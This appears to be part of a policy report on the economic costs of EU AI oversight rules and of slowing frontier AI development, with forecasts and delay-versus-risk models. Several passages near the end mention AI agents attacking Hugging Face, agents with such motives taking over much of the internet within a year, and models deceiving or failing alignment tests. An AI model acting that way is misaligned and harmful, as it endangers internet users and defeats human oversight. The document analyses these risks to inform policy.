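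Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) made a better comparison, between venture capital funding for technology firms in the EU and in the United States. They found that the EU firms completed fewer funding deals after the GDPR, at least in the short run.

Neither study isolates the effect of human oversight. The GDPR includes a right to human intervention, but the app developers mentioned data protection officers, legal advice and lost advertising revenue, and few free apps make the kind of decision that Article 22 covers. High-risk AI also differs from phone apps because its buyers are usually employers, banks or hospitals, which may pay more for a product they can defend in court. Only the more general finding carries over, namely that a fixed compliance cost can discourage small projects, including some that would have succeeded.

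### AI products that reached Europe late

Technology companies have delayed several AI products in the EU or withheld them altogether. The table lists five well-known cases from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Gap | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | GDPR |
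| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Withheld from developers based in the EU | None announced | Mainly the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

The GDPR cases were about personal data. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Google and Meta for the EU, said Google had not given it enough information about Bard's effects on privacy. In June 2024 it asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' public posts. Only about nine months of Meta's 18-month delay came after that request, so the law may not explain the rest. Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment when it withheld its image models, but it continued to offer text-only models.

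Apple blamed the delay on European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some functions to rivals. Apple argued that opening them could endanger users' privacy and security. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in American English on Macs from October 2024, because the EU had not applied these duties to the Mac's operating system. The AI itself was therefore legal in Europe. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish only in the release that brought the features to European iPhones, so many people would have waited for their own language anyway.

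None of the five disputes was about whether people could supervise, override or stop the AI. Article 14 did not apply yet, and it wouldn't normally cover a general chatbot or a translation feature even now. All five products came from very large companies, which have the resources to bargain with regulators and an interest in blaming a law they want changed.

The list can't include products that nobody built, and some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might stay out of high-risk AI altogether to avoid the costs. The study also found that qualified assessors were in extremely short supply, so certification could delay medical devices and other products that need an outside assessor.

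### Is regulation holding Europe back?

In a 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulatory burdens can put European companies at a disadvantage. According to Meyers (2024) in *Implementing the AI Act*, this report and another by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, led the European Commission to promise to simplify its rules.

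The argument is most persuasive for small firms because compliance has fixed costs. By the 2021 study's estimates, a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one high-risk product to market. An American company with 10,000 employees and dozens of products could spread such costs over a much larger business.

Others reply that Europe's main problems have other causes, and Draghi's report also supports this view. It cites a fragmented internal market, a shortage of risk capital, and electricity prices two to three times those in the United States. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, welcomed the 2025 proposal but warned that simplification alone wouldn't end Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

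A comparison with Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, supports this view. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $4.5 billion in Britain. Even per head, the American figure was about five times as high. Britain did have data protection rules much like the EU's, so the comparison is better evidence about the AI Act than about the GDPR.

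Adoption also varies widely under the same rules. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. EU law applies equally in both countries, so it can't explain a gap that large, although it might still lower adoption in both.

Comparing investment before and after the EU passed the AI Act is a risky way to judge the law's effect, as *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows. Infrastructure seemed to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but its share was 28% when the researchers counted EU member states alone. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so one or two of them could hide a law's effect or make it look as if the law had an effect when it had none.

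The same paper reports that the median of an AI hiring index across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.8 in 2024, the year the Act entered into force, and to about 8 in 2025. These figures make a collapse in AI hiring hard to believe, but they don't show that the Act helped, because the boom that followed ChatGPT could have outweighed any harm.

Some scholars go further and expect regulation to speed up adoption. The European Parliament briefing cites Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the AI Act could increase public trust and give firms the legal clarity to innovate more confidently. It also cites others who fear that complying with the Act will slow innovation. The trust argument is plausible for a hospital that won't buy a diagnostic tool without assurances, but nobody can test it for Article 14 until companies sell products as compliant with that article.

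An oversight requirement can speed up a product's launch when the alternative is a ban. Utah let Nolla's AI prescribe acne treatments only under an agreement that required physicians to review its early decisions. Without a way to supervise the AI, the state might have kept the product off the market.

### Which products an oversight duty could stop

Human oversight requirements are most likely to discourage products whose main appeal is that they run without people. In the consultation before the AI Act, some respondents warned that such requirements could deter companies from introducing fully automated technologies in Europe.

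Suppose an insurer pays €1 per claim for software that settles small claims. If a person paid €30 an hour has to spend three minutes approving each decision, the price rises to €2.50, and the insurer may no longer want the software. If one person instead spends 20 hours a week monitoring 10,000 claims, oversight adds only six cents per claim. The AI Act normally allows this kind of monitoring, so it threatens such products much less than a law like Arkansas's, which reserves final decisions in public bodies for employees.

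On present evidence, the AI Act's oversight duties look affordable for most products. No documented delay in an EU launch has been traced to them, but most of them haven't taken effect yet, so there is also little basis for blaming them for Europe's position in AI. The claim that they are harmless relies on a 2021 estimate that ignored delay.

After December 2027, researchers will be able to run a better test by comparing European launches of hiring tools, which will be high-risk, with launches of similar business software that isn't. They could use Britain as a second comparison. This would supply the control group that the app study lacked. The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to release products just before the deadline, and that rush could make the following months look like a collapse in innovation. Researchers would therefore have to look well beyond those months.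 The Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). By then, there will be little more than a year of experience with stand-alone high-risk systems, and even less with AI in products such as medical devices.

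## What would it cost to slow the development of the most capable models?

Developers and governments delayed frontier models several times in 2026. Some delays kept a finished model from customers while the company's researchers could keep building the next one. Others slowed the research itself, which has a far greater effect on how soon the most powerful models arrive.

### The delays of 2026

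Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to alignment projects.

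*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require every frontier developer to observe such a waiting period, starting at 60 to 90 days.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

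The American government caused delays too. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

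| Delay | Length | Who mainly has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next training run | At least 6 weeks | Researchers first, customers later |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Researchers |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a later model followed in November | Customers |
| US government access before release | Up to 30 days per model | Customers, if the company holds the release for it |
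| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | 19 days | Customers |

A company can use a model internally while officials examine it, so the 30-day review may delay customers' access by a month without slowing research. Anthropic's 14-day wait may slow research without delaying customers' access. Someone who worries about unsafe products should prefer the 30-day review, and someone who worries about AI that builds better AI should prefer the 14-day wait.

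Investors did not seem to treat Anthropic's measures as expensive. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons.

### How six weeks shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of two to three days but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

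The project's model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an AI needs before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Their preferred method, described in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is to measure how much AI already speeds up programmers, work out how quickly that gain doubles, and extend the trend.

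In the next stage of the model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This feedback loop leads first to a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human ones, and then to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

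Postponing one training run interrupts very little of this loop. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods and continue post-training, the later stages that teach an existing model to reason and carry out tasks. When the postponed run starts in January, it can use methods discovered since November, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The company loses the six weeks of help that the new model would have given its researchers.

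A simplified calculation shows how small that loss can be. Let r be the speed of research with the old model and s its speed with the new one. A delay of D days then sets research back by

D(1 − r/s) days.

If the new model makes research 6% faster, a 42-day delay sets research back 2.4 days, close to the forecasters' median. If it makes research 25% faster, the delay sets research back 8.4 days.

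This reasoning assumes that researchers can get most of the way to dangerous capabilities without the postponed run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If that is wrong, everything may have to wait for the new model, and postponing the run could delay dangerous capabilities by nearly the full six weeks. A median estimate can fail to reflect that possibility. If there is a one-in-four chance of a 42-day delay, and the delay is otherwise two and a half days, the median is still two and a half days, but the average is about 12.

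### Why a two-week wait does more

By the same project's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a longer delay than the six-week postponement if the company kept to it for every new model, because its researchers would always be working with an AI two weeks older than the best one available. Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the project's model to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

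| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because the feedback loop speeds up. A two-week-old model is almost as good as the latest when progress is slow, but it falls further behind when AI does most of the research. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, and Gould and Bostock give this as the reason that even a 60-day wait causes a delay of only four months.

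Four months is much less than Amodei hopes for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this discussion, Amodei (2026) argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The postponement and the waiting period are both much shorter than that.

Lifland calls his assumptions generous, because the 60-to-90-day estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A real law might cover only models that are "significantly" better, and a company could then avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that would be harder to avoid this way. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor and use that version only for safety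 tests until the wait ended. The rule would cover any version substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a series of small updates would eventually trigger a new wait.

The same proposal lets training continue during the waiting period, partly because a ban on training the next version would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The waiting period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those of large groups of agents working together for a long time, are hard to find quickly. Its main value for human oversight may be that people can examine a model before it starts changing the code that will produce its successor, even if the wait hardly delays superintelligence.

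### If every developer slowed down

A delay at one company matters less if a rival is close behind. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability in July and its closest rival in September. If the leader alone stopped all work for six months, the capability would arrive only two months later, and the less careful company might then be in front.

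If all American developers stopped together, the world could gain as much time as their lead over China, or less if Chinese companies copied or stole American methods. Gaining several years would require China to stop too.

But wider participation would not help much if companies postponed only pretraining. Researchers at every company would keep improving their methods, as Anthropic's will, so by the forecasters' reasoning the world would still gain only days.

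Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress that builds up during a partial pause an "overhang". They discuss a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. But developers would keep discovering better methods during the pause, so a company could quickly make up the delayed progress if it broke the promise or the limit was lifted, and anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately.

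They also point out that a developer could cheat, because a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They would still welcome Pachocki's limits, because they think an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would slow both the discovery and the use of new methods. This cap would also leave an overhang, because a company could later switch its chips back to research.

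The project's larger plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long would need the kind of inspections that Scher and colleagues describe, because the reward for secretly breaking the agreement would grow with the overhang.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting and how much safer the waiting makes them. Count a good outcome as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. If developers go ahead now and the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value is 1 − p. Suppose that a delay costs a share d of the benefit and lowers the chance of catastrophe by x. The expected value becomes (1 − d)(1 − p + x), and the delay pays if

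x > (1 − p)d/(1 − d).

With p = 10% and d = 1%, x must exceed about 0.9 percentage points, so the delay has to bring the risk below about 9.1%.

A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so it can be worthwhile only if the share of AI's benefit it loses (d) is smaller than the chance of catastrophe (p). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% should reject any delay that loses 1% of the benefit, even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts it at 50% should accept the same delay if it lowers the risk by just over half a percentage point. People who disagree only about p can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

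Nobody has measured d or x, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each modeled what these quantities depend on.

### Bostrom and the patients who cannot wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. The paper deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive.

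Its first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, the yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance x of immediate universal death satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. These limits describe average life expectancy, and a person can accept the arithmetic without thinking that a 97% risk of killing everyone is acceptable.

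In the next model, the launch can be delayed. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table shows this tradeoff for a starting risk of 30%, using Bostrom's two life expectancies and assuming a constant death rate before the launch.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk at which further waiting stops paying | Best time to wait |
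|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 69% | None |

Bostrom also finds that the longest waits are best when safety progress is neither fast nor very slow. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress makes it pointless. In most of the paper's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. If people care less about the distant future, waiting becomes more attractive, because centuries of extra life count for less while an early death counts almost as much as before. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, caring less about the distant future can make waiting less attractive, because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

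The results depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average. But the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because many people are young. At 0.75%, the best wait in the third row grows from 4.5 to about 15 years. The right answer for people alive today is somewhere in between, because their death rate will rise as they age.

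The break-even formula gives the safety gain that a one-year delay needs if p is 10%.

| Whose benefit counts | Cost of a one-year delay (d) | Safety gain needed (x) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at the current death rate | 0.75% | 0.7 percentage points |
| People alive today, at a constant 2.5% a year | 2.5% | 2.3 percentage points |
| Everyone who might live in the next million years | At most 0.0001% | Less than 0.0001 percentage points |

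Most of the disagreement over Bostrom's paper is about the choice between the first two rows and the last. If future generations count as much as people alive now, extinction destroys nearly everything of value, while a year's wait loses almost none of it. Bostrom made that point in 2003, and the new paper leaves it for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

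However, the paper finds that for many settings of its model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. Anthropic's 14-day wait roughly follows this pattern, though it is far shorter than most of the waits in the table and comes before an AI model is used in research rather than before the public uses it.

If the six-week postponement delays everything by two and a half days, about 425,000 people will die during that delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the postponement would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 20,000. That is a small reduction to expect from six weeks of better security and alignment work by more than 100 extra people, provided their work makes AI in general safer and not just one company's model.

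### Jones and the value of getting richer

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, using advanced AI for one more year raises consumption by g and carries a risk δ of ending humanity. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. People should go on using the AI until

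v = g/δ.

In the United States, economists usually value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5. Because v is already above 5, life is too valuable to risk, and people should stop at once. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

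How long they should continue at δ = 1% depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of using the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Total risk of extinction accepted | 33% | 4% | 2% |

With γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, so people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ = 2, money can improve life only up to a limit. On Jones's numbers, life today is worth 6 and life with infinite wealth is worth 7, so infinite wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. In the break-even formula, d is small because the lives of people who wait are already worth most of what wealth could make them worth.

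Jones makes an exception for AI that saves lives. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they count in the same units as the risk of extinction. Markus Academy (2025), a lecture series at Princeton, explains that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare treats the death of 10% of people like a 10% chance that everybody dies. If AI greatly reduced mortality, such a planner would accept a large risk even with γ = 2. Jones and Bostrom agree on this, so much of the apparent conflict between them depends on whether advanced AI will mainly bring wealth or cures.

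In Jones's simple model, unlike Bostrom's, the yearly risk stays the same however long people wait. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much risk the benefits justify, but not whether a pause would reduce that risk. Bostrom notes that Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include safety gains from pausing.

Jones also points out that poorer people should be willing to accept more risk. By the same formula, with γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept about a 10% risk of extinction even at δ = 2%, where the average American should stop immediately. A worldwide slowdown could therefore suit rich countries better than poor ones, although everyone would share the risk of going ahead.

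### Does waiting make AI safer?

Amodei supports slowing down partly because researchers could now make good use of the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show many of the faults that researchers want to understand. Amodei's second reason is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He fears that agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

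At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, a two-year delay would lose about 4.9% of the benefit, so to break even it would have to remove 4.6 of the 10 points of risk. At today's actual death rate, it would have to remove about 1.4 points. If one or two extra years could "greatly reduce the risk", as Amodei claims, the reduction would easily reach 1.4 points and might reach 4.6. His claim is a judgement, and no experiment supports a particular number.

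Others want to go much further. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz's later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

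Delay may not help, for several reasons. Researchers may not know what to do with the time, in which case x is close to zero. An overhang could make later progress faster and harder to follow. Some alignment problems may appear only in models that nobody has trained yet, and work on today's models wouldn't solve them. This last point applies Amodei's own argument about 2023 to 2026, and it is a reason to train a model and then wait before using it, rather than postpone the training.

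Delay could even increase the risk. Suppose a careful developer can cut its risk from 10% to 6% by waiting a year, but there is a 20% chance that a rival with a risk of 30% overtakes it. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10.8%, slightly worse than before. If the chance of being overtaken is only 10%, the overall risk falls to 8.4%. That would justify a one-year delay at the current death rate, but not at 2.5% a year. This is the danger in the race models, and it is why Amodei rejects a full stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland proposes bringing the rival into the agreement, which would make a long delay much safer, but the developer could not arrange that alone.

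A pause might also last longer than anybody intended. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. If so, a one-year pause might lose us ten years of benefits, and d would be about ten times as large. The argument is weaker against short delays, because investors reacted calmly to Anthropic's.

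The argument that a slowdown would harm patients is strong, and it doesn't depend on forecasts of superintelligence. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a slowdown delays a cure by a year, some people will die because of it. The number depends on whether the cure needs the next frontier model. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models during a pause in frontier training, and a rule can exempt specialised medical AI. A slowdown that also withdrew existing models, as the American government briefly did in June, would do much more harm each day to patients and everyone else.

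### Who sets the pace?

Companies that want to slow down say they cannot do it alone. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now, so people with very different estimates of p and d could sign it.

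Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed common limits, and limiting everyone's pace can protect the leader's position. Outsiders therefore have a reason to check the company's estimates, because a developer that profits from its models may underestimate the risk, and one that is ahead may overestimate the benefit of making everyone wait.

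Amodei's proposals would give some of this power to others. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the company's claims. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over every decision to block, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. An official deciding whether to stop a training run would have the same problem as anyone using the formula. She would know how long the delay would last and roughly what it would cost, but she would have to guess how much it would improve safety.
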